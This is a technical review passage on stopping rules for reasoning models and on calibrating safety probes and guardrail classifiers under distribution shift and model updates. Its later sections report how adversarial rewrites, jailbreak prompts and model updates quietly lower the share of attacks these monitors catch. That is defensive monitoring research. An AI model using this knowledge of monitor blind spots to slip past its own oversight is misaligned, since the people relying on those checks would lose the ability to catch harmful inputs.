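This works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fraction λ_t of it on the signal being above its average. The method chooses λ_t between 0 and 1/2, using only earlier differences, and raises it after a run of gains. When the gambler's money, E_t, reaches 1/α, where the user chooses α, the method stops the reasoning and accepts the current answer. A second gambler bets in the same way on the signal falling, and the method gives up on the problem when that gambler has won enough.

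Suppose the signal holds steady at 0.2, then jumps to 1 and stays there. The first difference is 0.76, but λ is still zero because there were no earlier gains. Each later chunk multiplies the evidence, by 1.35 at first and by less as the average catches up. With α = 0.1, the evidence passes 10 at the tenth chunk after the jump. With α = 0.01, it passes 100 at the 26th.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. If the signal has no tendency to exceed its running average, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that E_t ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This bound holds over the whole trace, so the method can check after every chunk without raising the chance of a false alarm above α.

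Lee and colleagues tested three models on four mathematics benchmarks, for 12 combinations in total. They compared their method with Conformal Thinking, calibrated on 50 validation traces. Full reasoning was 72.6% accurate. With at most half the tokens and only the rule for accepting answers, their method was 56.7% accurate and the best version of Conformal Thinking was 54.5% accurate. When both methods could also give up on problems, the figures were 57.4% and 44.1%.

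This comparison somewhat favors the new method. Dong and colleagues say Conformal Thinking uses a margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, which they found hurts performance a lot even with larger calibration sets. The new method also still requires some calibration to choose α. The comparison uses the values of α that give the best accuracy at each level of token use, but a developer with no data from a task wouldn't know which values those are.

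A more serious limitation is that the bound applies to the signal, not to the correctness of the answer. The theorem defines a false alarm as a stop when the signal had no tendency to rise. If a model settles on a wrong answer, the stability signal does rise, so stopping there is not a false alarm under this definition.

Lee and colleagues' measurements show that α is not an error rate. With α = 0.1, the method accepted a wrong answer that full reasoning would have corrected on 26% of all traces, and with α = 0.01, it did so on 13%. Dong and colleagues limited the same kind of loss to 5%, and most of their calibrated rules stayed below that even on tasks they were not calibrated for. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different models and save different amounts of computation.

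Lee and colleagues also derive a weaker bound for signals that do tend to rise, equal to α times a constant c. Their measured values of c for accepting an answer ranged from 158 to 1,118. With α = 0.01, the bound is at least 1.58, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. They recommend adding a calibration step when an application needs a strict limit on errors. Learn-then-Test could provide this step by testing candidate values of α in order from smallest to largest.

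The running average has part of the effect of ORCA's updates. Both methods compare each step with earlier steps in the same trace, and both reset for the next input. But the running average is a single number, so subtracting it resembles moving the threshold or the offset b. ORCA changes W, so its penalty depends on which earlier hidden states the current one resembles. A chunk's influence on the running average also halves about every 14 chunks, while ORCA's earlier updates do not decay.

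Lee and colleagues treat a repeated answer as evidence for stopping, whereas ORCA treats a repeated hidden state as evidence against it. The running average works poorly with signals that rise early and then level off, because the difference shrinks to zero. When Lee and colleagues used the model's confidence as the signal, without the rule for giving up, no value of α reduced token use to 70% of full reasoning. A fixed probe's score could level off in the same way, but they did not test one.

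### Restoring coverage on a stream

Another group of methods adjusts a classifier's error rate as a stream of inputs arrives. Most of them come from conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single label. For a probe that detects harmful prompts, the set might contain "harmful", "harmless" or both, and including both amounts to declining to decide. Coverage is the share of cases where the set contains the true label.

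Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, uses feedback to correct how often its prediction sets contain the true label. When a set misses the true label, the method makes later sets larger. It does not require successive inputs to come from the same distribution, but it needs the true label after every prediction.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed. For each input, its method either outputs a set or requests the true label, and it gets no feedback on the sets it outputs. It requests labels at random, with probability T^(−1/3) for a stream of T inputs. Each label shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that input, and the method then favours thresholds that have done well so far.

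The test used 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 adversarial rewrites, with a text classifier trained only on ordinary prompts. The classifier's accuracy was 78.5% on the ordinary prompts and 59.1% on the rewrites. The method used labels for about 5% of inputs. Adaptive conformal inference used every label and produced somewhat smaller prediction sets at similar coverage.

The guarantee is much looser than these results. With 32 candidate thresholds and 8,584 prompts, the formula of Skalse and colleagues allows expected coverage to fall up to 23 percentage points below the chosen level. Lowering that limit to 5 points would take about 840,000 prompts. But the guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs fixed in advance, including one designed to fool the classifier.

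Weighted conformal prediction needs no new labels at all. It gives each old calibration case a weight equal to the density ratio

w(h) = p_new(h) / p_old(h)

so that cases resembling the new inputs count for more. Suppose 80% of calibration cases are easy, with a 1% error rate, and 20% are hard, with a 20% error rate. The overall error rate is 4.8%. If new traffic is half easy and half hard, the weights are 0.625 and 2.5, and the reweighted error rate is 10.5%, which is the correct figure for the new mix. The method assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, and that the relation between hidden states and labels has stayed the same. It also needs calibration cases that resemble the new inputs.

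The density ratio is unknown in practice, so Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, estimated it by training a logistic regression to tell old inputs from new ones using the classifiers' internal representations. Each input's weight is the estimated odds that it is new, limited to between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four safety classifiers, this estimate failed. The logistic regression separated old cases from new ones perfectly, so it scored every calibration case as very unlike the new inputs and gave each the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights change almost nothing, and coverage rose by 0 to 10 points. Part of that rise came from how the formula treats the new case, not from adaptation. The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, was also misleading because it was at its maximum of 300, which normally indicates healthy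 weights.

The fourth classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, did better. On paraphrased harmful prompts, reweighting raised its coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%, still below the 90% target. On prompts with adversarial suffixes, reweighting raised coverage by only 2 percentage points.

Part of the cause is that the representations have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, while there were only 300 calibration cases. Leong randomly split unshifted data for one of the collapsed classifiers into "old" and "new" sets. A logistic regression separated the two sets with 94% accuracy on its training data, but its AUROC on held-out data was 0.53. ORCA's hidden states have at least 5,120 dimensions, so the same estimate would probably fail there without a much larger sample.

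Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions restored much of the lost coverage in the one kind of shift where Leong tested this, a switch to public jailbreak prompts. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, coverage fell sharply again for both models.

However, these coverage figures are hard to interpret. All the calibration cases were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs, a change the method is not designed to handle. Leong also did not measure the size of the sets, and coverage can rise simply because more sets contain both labels.

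A more modest use of unlabelled data is to detect when recalibration is needed. Leong's monitor compares the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample. In 694 of 800 simulated streams, it raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the shift. The shifts were large, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. On an ordinary mix of chat, code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate for the DeBERTa classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, so a developer has to set the alarm threshold using traffic as varied as the classifier will receive in use.

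## What the ORCA experiments show

ORCA saves about a quarter more reasoning steps than a fixed probe on new problems similar to those used for its training and calibration, with nearly the same error rate. Its results on unfamiliar benchmarks are less consistent, and the published ablations do not show how much of the gain comes from updating the probe during use.

### Stopping recorded traces

Zhou and colleagues assembled 5,000 mathematics problems from three public collections, using 3,000 for training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning traces. They then ran the traces through three other models, Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, to produce hidden states, and used separate probes for each model. The experiments therefore measure where a probe on one model would have stopped a trace generated by another. They don't test whether a model's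 hidden states carry more or less information when it does the reasoning itself.

The baseline is the fixed linear probe from Thought Calibration. The main results give savings in steps, but savings in tokens are almost the same. On Qwen2.5-32B, plain ORCA saves 47.5% of steps and 47.1% of tokens.

A stop counts as an error if the trace has not yet reached a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues exclude problems that the full trace never solves, because stopping early can't make those answers any worse. Their plot of savings per problem covers 902 test problems, which suggests that they excluded about a tenth. Excluding them makes sense for measuring the harm from early stopping, but the savings then cover only solvable problems, and a developer can't tell in advance which ones those are. If ORCA tends to let traces that never reach a correct answer run to the end, as its update rule suggests,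 it would save less on a full mix of problems.

The error rate also ignores later changes of answer, so stopping a trace after it has switched from a right answer to a wrong one does not count as an error. Such switches are probably rare, since Kang and colleagues seldom saw reasoning models change their answers.

### Savings on familiar problems

With a 10% risk target and probes trained on correctness, plain ORCA saved 47.5% of steps on Qwen2.5-32B, the variant with learned projections saved 41.4%, and the fixed probe saved 38.0%. Training the probes on agreement with the final answer instead gave savings of 40.7%, 39.7% and 34.5%, respectively.

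Any stopping rule can save more by making more errors. The fixed probe alone went from 22.0% savings at a 5.5% error rate to 62.5% savings at a 20.8% error rate as the target rose from 5% to 20%. A difference in savings is therefore hard to interpret unless the error rates match. Zhou and colleagues report results at four risk targets, which is enough to estimate by linear interpolation what the fixed probe would have saved at ORCA's exact error rates. (The estimate in the first row extrapolates slightly.)

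| Risk target | Error rate of plain ORCA | Savings of plain ORCA | Estimated savings of the fixed probe at the same error rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 28.2% | 21.4% | 6.8 |
| 10% | 11.0% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 8.3 |
| 15% | 15.2% | 57.5% | 49.5% | 8.0 |
| 20% | 19.2% | 67.3% | 58.8% | 8.5 |

Plain ORCA still has an advantage at every target, though at the 10% target it shrinks from 9.5 points to about 8. With agreement labels, the advantage at that target is about 7 points. The projected variant does worse on this comparison. With agreement labels, its lead falls from 5.2 points to 1.6, because its error rate was 11.3% and the fixed probe would have saved about 38.1% at that rate.

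On the other two models, ORCA saved more steps and also made fewer errors, so these results favour it more clearly. On QwQ-32B, plain ORCA saved 39.4% of steps at an 8.1% error rate, while the fixed probe saved 29.5% at 9.4%. On Llama-3.3-70B, plain ORCA saved 42.4% at 9.0%, and the fixed probe saved 35.4% at 10.4%. On Qwen2.5-32B, the median saving per problem was 44.4% for plain ORCA and 31.3% for the fixed probe, so a few extreme cases don't account for the gain.

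The error rates on Qwen2.5-32B are higher than expected from the calibration procedure. A threshold passes the 10% target only if it makes at most about 84 errors on the 1,000 calibration problems, so error rates on the test problems should usually be below 10%. All three probes trained on correctness had error rates between 10.3% and 11.0%. They were tested on the same 902 problems, which may be a little harder than the calibration problems. The standard error of each rate is about one percentage point.

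Zhou and colleagues also trained and calibrated plain ORCA with ten random seeds. Savings averaged 47.4% (standard deviation 0.4 points), and the error rate averaged 11.2% (standard deviation 0.3 points). The result therefore doesn't depend on a lucky training run, but these repeats give little evidence of how it would vary with a different set of problems.

### Unseen benchmarks

To test transfer, Zhou and colleagues applied the same probes and thresholds to five benchmarks without retraining or recalibration. MATH-500 contains competition problems that are mostly easier than the training problems. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The other three are the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 30 problems each. The table gives savings, then error rate, for probes trained on correctness with a 10% target.

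| Benchmark | Fixed probe | Plain ORCA | ORCA with projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 24.8%, 0.8% errors | 63.7%, 2.3% errors | 67.0%, 2.1% errors |
| GPQA-Diamond | 64.3%, 27.0% errors | 71.5%, 30.0% errors | 66.5%, 21.0% errors |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8%, 5.0% errors | 29.3%, 15.0% errors | 29.5%, 10.0% errors |
| AIME 2025 | 13.9%, no errors | 26.5%, 5.6% errors | 25.8%, no errors |
| AIME 2026 | 14.7%, 5.0% errors | 19.8%, 5.0% errors | 13.4%, 5.0% errors |
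| Average | 26.7%, 7.6% errors | 42.2%, 11.6% errors | 40.4%, 7.6% errors |

On MATH-500, both versions of ORCA kept their error rates far below the 10% target, but the fixed probe's was even lower, at 0.8%. The fixed probe's threshold was therefore much too strict for this benchmark. With a lower threshold it would have saved more than 24.8%, but the paper doesn't report how much it would have saved at a 2% error rate. The result shows that ORCA's threshold transferred better to easier problems, which is valuable to a developer who can't recalibrate, but not that ORCA is better at telling solved problems from unsolved ones.

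On GPQA-Diamond, all three probes missed the target by a wide margin, so updating the probe did not make a threshold from open-ended mathematics safe for multiple-choice science. Plain ORCA saved 7.2 points more than the fixed probe and made errors on 3 points more of the problems. On the familiar problems, the fixed probe saved another 2.3 to 3.2 points for each extra point of error, so lowering its threshold might have saved about as much for the same increase in errors. The projected variant saved slightly more than the fixed probe with fewer errors, though with agreement labels both had an error rate of 32.8%.

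The projected variant's best result is in the averages at the bottom of the table, where its savings are 13.7 points higher than the fixed probe's at the same average error. MATH-500 accounts for about 60% of that gain. Compared with the fixed probe, the projected variant made fewer errors on GPQA-Diamond and more on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, and these differences cancel out in the average. Plain ORCA has the highest average savings of the three, but its average error is above the target.

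A separate study shows that comparing probes by token savings alone can be badly misleading when their error rates differ. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) retrained the fixed probes of Thought Calibration on four newer models. One of these models, Ministral-3-14B, solved 88.1% of the AIME 2025 problems with full reasoning. A probe trained on agreement saved 66% of the tokens, but accuracy fell to 9.4%. A probe trained on correctness saved 20%, and accuracy fell to 59.4%.

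The AIME results come from very few problems. Zhou and colleagues left out the unsolved ones, and the reported error rates are consistent with 20 remaining problems in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. If those counts are right, the error rates of 5%, 15% and 10% on AIME 2024 correspond to one, three and two errors. An exact 95% confidence interval for three errors in 20 problems is 3% to 38%, which includes both the 10% target and rates far above it.

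The usual error bars understate this uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the standard formula usually gives intervals much too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. If there are no errors in 18 problems, for example, the formula gives an error bar of zero, whereas an exact interval includes error rates up to 19%. Running ten seeds doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because they all use the same problems. The error rate on AIME 2024 was 15.0% with all ten seeds.

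Generating new traces could also change the result. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that a model's accuracy on AIME 2025 can differ by 5 to 10 percentage points between two runs, even when each run averages five attempts per problem. Zhou and colleagues don't describe repeating their experiments with new traces.

### The missing control

Unlike the fixed probe, ORCA uses all 5,120 numbers in the hidden state instead of 256 coordinates, trains its starting weights through simulated updates, and keeps updating during use. Zhou and colleagues ran ablations to separate the effects of these differences. The table groups their results by how the probe got its starting weights and whether it updated them during use. All results shown are for correctness labels and a 10% target.

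| Starting weights | Savings without updates | Savings with updates |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with projections | 17.3% | 25.4% |
| Ordinary training, plain | 23.9% | Not reported |
| Training through the updates, plain | Not reported | 47.5% |
| Training through the updates, with projections | Not reported | 41.4% |

The reported tables don't compare plain ORCA with the same trained weights when the updates are switched off and the threshold is recalibrated. That comparison would show how much of ORCA's gain comes from the updates. If the frozen version saved 30%, the updates would account for most of the gain, but if it saved 46%, a developer could drop them and use a fixed probe with ORCA's starting weights.

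Zhou and colleagues conclude from the ablations that both loops are essential. The same linear probe saves 23.9% with ordinary training and 47.5% with the full method, and updates add 8.1 points even with random weights. The comparison with random weights is the only direct evidence that the updates help, because it changes nothing else. It suggests that comparing each step with earlier ones is useful even without training.

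However, this evidence comes from a very weak probe. Part of the gain may come from accepting more errors, since the error rate rose from 9.1% to 9.9%. The effect may also depend on the particular random weights. If the two projection matrices were independent, the similarity between a stored step and a new one could be positive or negative by chance, so the updates might as easily have raised later scores as lowered them. A trained probe may already detect most of what the updates add to a random probe.

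The comparison with ordinary training changes both the starting weights and the updates during use. Its baseline is also weak, because the ordinarily trained version of ORCA's probe did much worse than the fixed probe from Thought Calibration. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the training set's about 150,000 steps come from only 3,000 problems. Reducing the hidden states to 256 coordinates, as Thought Calibration does, limits overfitting and brought savings to 38.0%.

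The length of training may have further disadvantaged the ordinary probe. Like plain ORCA, it went through the data 20 times, but a probe that overfits might do better with fewer passes. The projected variant, for example, saved 41.4% after 10 passes and 32.4% after 50. Zhou and colleagues chose 20 passes for plain ORCA and 10 for the projected variant by comparing savings. The savings they compared match the test results exactly, so they seem to have used the test problems to choose the number of passes.

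Training through the updates might reduce overfitting even if the updates do little during use. Each simulated update subtracts a multiple of an earlier hidden state from the weights, which tends to cancel features that stay the same throughout a trace, such as the topic of the problem. The outer loop then gains less from memorising which problems have early solutions and more from detecting what changes when a solution appears. This conjecture would explain how the outer loop could produce good starting weights for a fixed probe.

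One example in the ORCA paper shows why the control matters. On a test problem, the fixed probe never reached its threshold of 0.77, while ORCA passed its threshold of 0.83 at step 22 and saved 41% of the trace. Since updates almost always lower later scores, a frozen probe with ORCA's starting weights and threshold would probably have stopped at step 22 or earlier. The updates could still have helped by preventing an earlier, wrong stop on this problem or others.

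Switching off the updates after training would be an incomplete test, because ORCA's starting weights are meant to work with updates and may give early scores that are too high without them. This mismatch could explain a poor result from the frozen version. A second control would train the probe with the update step size set to zero from the start, using the same loss, data order and number of passes. The ordinary training in the ablation comes close to this, but the paper doesn't say whether its loss and batches were the same.

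### A hundredfold change in step size

Zhou and colleagues tried five values of the inner step size η, from 0.001 to 0.1. Savings stayed between 46.1% and 46.3% with correctness labels and at 41.8% with agreement labels. The main results, at η = 0.01, are 47.5% and 40.7%, so some other detail of the set-up must have differed. Letting the outer loop learn the step size of the projected variant also made little difference, raising savings from 41.4% to 42.1%.

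The ORCA paper presents the flat result across step sizes as robustness, since a developer needn't tune the step size η. But if updates during use produced much of the gain, making them a hundred times larger should change the result. In the earlier example with a squared norm of 100, an update lowers the score of a repeated hidden state from 0.60 to 0.59 at η = 0.001, and to 0.08 at η = 0.1. Updates this different should stop many traces at different steps. The flat result suggests that the gain may come mostly from the outer loop.

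Recalibration could explain why large changes in the scores leave the savings almost the same. If the updates lower the logit by 1 at every step of every trace, then lowering the threshold's logit by 1 stops every trace at the same step as before. Learn-then-Test would find this threshold, because it runs the updates during calibration. If the drop grows with each step but is the same for every problem, updating is equivalent to a fixed probe with a threshold that rises along the trace. Updating can do something that a simple threshold schedule can't only if the drop differs between problems or between kinds of steps.

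A near-uniform fall is plausible because hidden states from the same layer share a common direction, which adds a similar amount to the penalty at every step. But the fall can't be exactly uniform, because the penalty also depends on earlier scores, which differ between problems. These differences should grow with the step size. If Zhou and colleagues retrained the probe for each setting, the outer loop may have compensated by learning different starting weights, but they don't say whether they retrained it.

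The savings could also be flat because the updates play a larger role and their effect has already reached its limit at η = 0.001. If the hidden states are as long as those Shin measured at the last layer of a smaller Qwen2.5 model, even this value of η would suppress repeated states almost completely. However, the scores in the trace that Zhou and colleagues plot don't collapse, which makes this explanation less likely.

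The results at small step sizes also raise a question about the ordinary baseline. As η approaches zero, training through the updates becomes ordinary training with a squared-error loss. If the updates at η = 0.001 are tiny, a probe trained through them should perform about as well as one with no updates. Yet it saved about 46%, while the ordinary probe saved 23.9%. Either the updates are not tiny, or the two training procedures differ in some other way that accounts for much of the gap. Measuring the size of the updates would help tell which.

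### Evidence from other methods with two loops

Researchers have run the missing kinds of control on other methods that combine an inner and an outer loop. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) studied MAML, which trains starting weights that can adapt to a new image-classification task from a few labelled examples. After training, they froze every layer except the last. Accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five, so most of the benefit was already in the starting weights.

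The last layer still had to adapt, because the same output could mean "dog" in one task and "apple" in another. ORCA updates only a last layer, but that layer's output has the same meaning on every problem, so this reason for adapting doesn't apply.

Updates may be useful for some reason other than reducing the inner loss. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) retrained language and image models with the inner update reversed, so that each step increased the inner loss. Performance hardly changed. Image classification accuracy, for example, was 79.3% with normal updates and 79.6% with reversed ones. In models trained normally, taking more inner steps during use lowered the inner loss but worsened the results.

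Liu and colleagues explain that the outer loop can compensate for the reversed sign through the targets it learns for the inner loop. ORCA is less able to compensate because its target is always zero. Even reversed updates carry information from earlier inputs to later ones, so Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that a model could do without updates.

Other controls suggest that updating helps. Niranjan, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *ChangeT3*, trained a network to find changed buildings in pairs of satellite images, then trained it again with the inner step size set to zero, which turns off the updates. The F1 score, which combines missed changes and false alarms, averaged 80.6 with updates and 78.6 without them, over three runs each. They used the test images to choose the best version of each network, so both scores may be somewhat too high. *Consolidating Reasoning with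 Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a method for combining several reasoning attempts by a language model. Neither the outer nor the inner loop was enough on its own, although removing the inner loop also changed the training task.

The updates have a narrower role in ORCA than in these methods. MAML's inner loop receives labelled examples of the new task, and the layers that Liu and colleagues studied use updates to pass information between tokens. In ORCA, the language model has already read the whole trace up to the current step, and the updates receive no information about whether the answer is right. This is some reason to expect a smaller benefit, but measuring it requires the missing control.

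## Adjusting the threshold or the inputs instead of the weights

A new version of a language model can shift all of a probe's scores but still leave attacks ranked above harmless prompts. A new threshold or a simple correction to the hidden states is then enough, and the probe's weights can stay the same. Most of the evidence on these fixes comes from probes that flag harmful prompts, tested before and after a change to the language model.

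### A shift of one standard deviation

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts, before the sigmoid, are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of attacks are normally distributed with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of attacks. An update then raises every score by 1. The old threshold is now 1.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so it flags about 9% of harmless prompts. Raising the threshold by 1 restores both original rates exactly.

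| Situation | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Every score rises by 1, old threshold | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Every score rises by 1, threshold raised by 1 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Every score falls by 1, old threshold | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |
| Only attack scores fall, by 1.5, old threshold | 1% | 20% | 0.86 |

A fall in all the scores is harder to notice than a rise, because the probe raises fewer false alarms while it misses most attacks. Recomputing the threshold doesn't help in the last row, because the harmless scores haven't moved and the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is still 2.33.

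### What model updates do to fixed probes

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then changed the models while keeping the probes fixed. Some changes quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs fewer resources to run. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

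| Update | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three families) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | None |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantised model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The probe's task mattered as much as the model update. Probes for personal information had big drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. When Duan retrained a sample of the damaged probes on the updated models, they regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. This means the updated models still contained most of the information, but the probes' old weights no longer extracted it well.

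In a second study, measuring AUROC alone would have missed most of the damage from model updates. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, made 18 before-and-after comparisons using 16 pairs of public models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then used the same probe and threshold on the new one. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in another. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

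The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. The share of attacks flagged also rose, from 40% to 79%. After a later update to the instruction-tuned model, its probe's false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, and the share of attacks flagged fell from 74% to 37%, much like the downward shift in the example.

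Eight of the ten rises were among the first nine comparisons, most of which replaced a base model with an instruction-tuned one. In most of the other nine, the model was already instruction-tuned before the update. This suggests that small updates are safer, but the two groups also differed in prompt format, and Shire and Kim don't separate its effect from that of update size.

They also do not establish why their probes kept their ranking so much better than Duan's. One possible reason is the choice of layer. Duan's figures cover six layers per model, including some a developer might not choose, whereas the 18 comparisons use the layer that worked best on the old model. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106. Duan also read the hidden state at the last token, while Shire and Kim averaged over tokens.

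General measures of similarity between the old and new models are not a reliable warning either. One standard measure, where 1 means identical up to rotation and rescaling, was at least 0.993 between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B at every layer tested, but the false-positive rate still tripled.

### Four repairs

None of the following repairs needs new labels, but some rely on old ones.

| Repair | What it changes | Prompts it needs |
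|---|---|---|
| Threshold reset | The threshold | Prompts already known to be harmless |
| Rank transfer | The threshold | Unlabelled traffic with a stable share of attacks |
| Restandardisation | The mean and spread used to scale each feature | Prompts with the same mix of classes as the training data |
| Realignment | The coordinates of the hidden state | Unlabelled prompts run through both models |

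### Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts

The simplest repair scores a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and sets

τ′ = the 99th percentile of z′(x) over the stored prompts x

where z′(x) is the unchanged probe's score on the new model's hidden state. A target other than 1% uses a different percentile. The developer has to keep the prompts themselves, because their old scores are not enough.

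Shire and Kim tried this with 1,000 prompts on the nine comparisons in their first group. The average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target with stored prompts, and to between 0.96 and 1.02 times with fresh ones. Detection didn't always recover as fully. On the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, the reset probe flagged 35% of attacks, down from 40% before the update. In most of the other comparisons, detection was close to its old level or above it.

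Those averages come from many random divisions of the data, so they hide how much a single reset can miss by. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% target, only about ten prompts lie above the threshold, and the standard error of the rate is about 0.3 percentage points. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of harmless examples needed:

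n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

Here p is the target rate and r is the relative error allowed at about 95% confidence. A 1% target needs about 1,600 prompts for an error within 50% of the target, and 6,400 for an error within 25%. At a target of 0.1%, both numbers are ten times larger. A developer who needs a guarantee can use Learn-then-Test, which, for the 1% target, would accept a threshold only if at most four of 1,000 harmless prompts exceeded it.

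Berlin's own method resets the whole false-positive curve at each model release. It converts raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% false-positive rate and 0.5 to 0.1%, so other software can keep the same thresholds. On held-out credit-card transactions, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate flagged 1.02% of legitimate payments. Berlin did not test the method on language-model probes.

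Resetting the threshold with stored prompts can correct for a change in the model, but not for a change in its users. If the model stays the same, the stored prompts get the same scores as before, so the reset returns the old threshold. Adjusting for a new kind of traffic requires fresh prompts that someone has checked are harmless.

When attacks are very rare, a developer can skip that check with little effect. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic flags at least 0.9% of harmless prompts. Skipping the check matters more if one prompt in a hundred is an attack. In the earlier example, the threshold would then flag only 0.37% of harmless prompts, and the share of attacks it catches would fall from 75% to 63%.

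For a probe used to decide when a model should stop reasoning, the closest equivalent to a set of harmless prompts is a set of steps where stopping would be too early. Identifying those steps requires an answer key or a completed trace.

### Checking the threshold from two moments

Before changing a threshold, a developer can estimate whether an update has made it wrong. Shire and Kim's check uses only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores, which are μ₀ and σ₀ on the old model and μ₁ and σ₁ on the new one. It estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed as

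G = Q((τ − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((τ − μ₀)/σ₀)

where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the one-standard-deviation example, G is 9.2.

They tested the check on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group, and measured the true change on separate harmless prompts. The table compares the check with three alternatives.

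| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of harmless prompts above the old threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Duan's criteria for a loss of AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |

Counting works about as well as the estimate and doesn't assume a normal distribution, so the formula has little practical advantage with 1,000 prompts. The general test for a change in the scores is much less useful, because many changes don't affect the tail above the threshold.

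Real updates often do more than shift every score by a constant, so the spread of the scores matters as well as the mean. On their second group of updates, Shire and Kim moved and stretched the old harmless scores to match the new mean and spread. This reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73% when they matched only the mean. In the 22 combinations where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the figures were 77% and 41%.

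### Carrying the threshold's rank over to new traffic

If no prompts are known to be harmless, a developer can keep the share of traffic that the probe flags constant. Let F_old(s) be the share of traffic scoring below s on the old model, and F_new(s) the same share on the new one. The new threshold is

τ′ = F_new⁻¹(F_old(τ))

If the old threshold was higher than 98% of traffic scores, the new one is set higher than 98% of the scores after the shift. This needs no labels, but it assumes that the share of attacks stays the same.

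In Shire and Kim's tests, the method brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, the rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target on their main dataset, and the probe caught only 21% to 23% of attacks.

This happens because the method makes the probe flag a fixed share of traffic. In the earlier example, with 1% attacks, the threshold flags 1.74% of traffic. If attacks rise to 5% and the flagged share stays the same, nearly all flagged prompts are attacks, and the threshold has to rise from 2.33 to about 3.4. The probe then catches 34% of attacks instead of 75%, even though the model and each prompt's score are unchanged. Any repair fitted on live traffic also depends on who sends that traffic.

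### When a new threshold is not enough

In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) compared two ways of damaging a set of artificial scores. Shifting all the scores by the same amount lowered accuracy from 0.735 to 0.550 and left AUROC unchanged. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered AUROC by up to 0.13. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of that lost to a weaker signal.

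A new threshold also can't correct a reversed probe, or scores that shift by different amounts for different kinds of prompt. For example, resetting the threshold could bring the overall false-positive rate back to 1% while the probe flags 5% of harmless coding questions and almost no other harmless prompts.

A developer can't detect a fall in attack scores, like the one in the last row of the first table, by scoring harmless prompts. After a model update, they can detect it by rescoring the labelled attacks left over from training. If the attacks have changed, the probe may still give those old examples high scores while missing the new ones.

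### Re-estimating each feature's mean and spread

Developers often standardise a hidden state before the probe reads it, by computing

(h_j − m_j) / s_j

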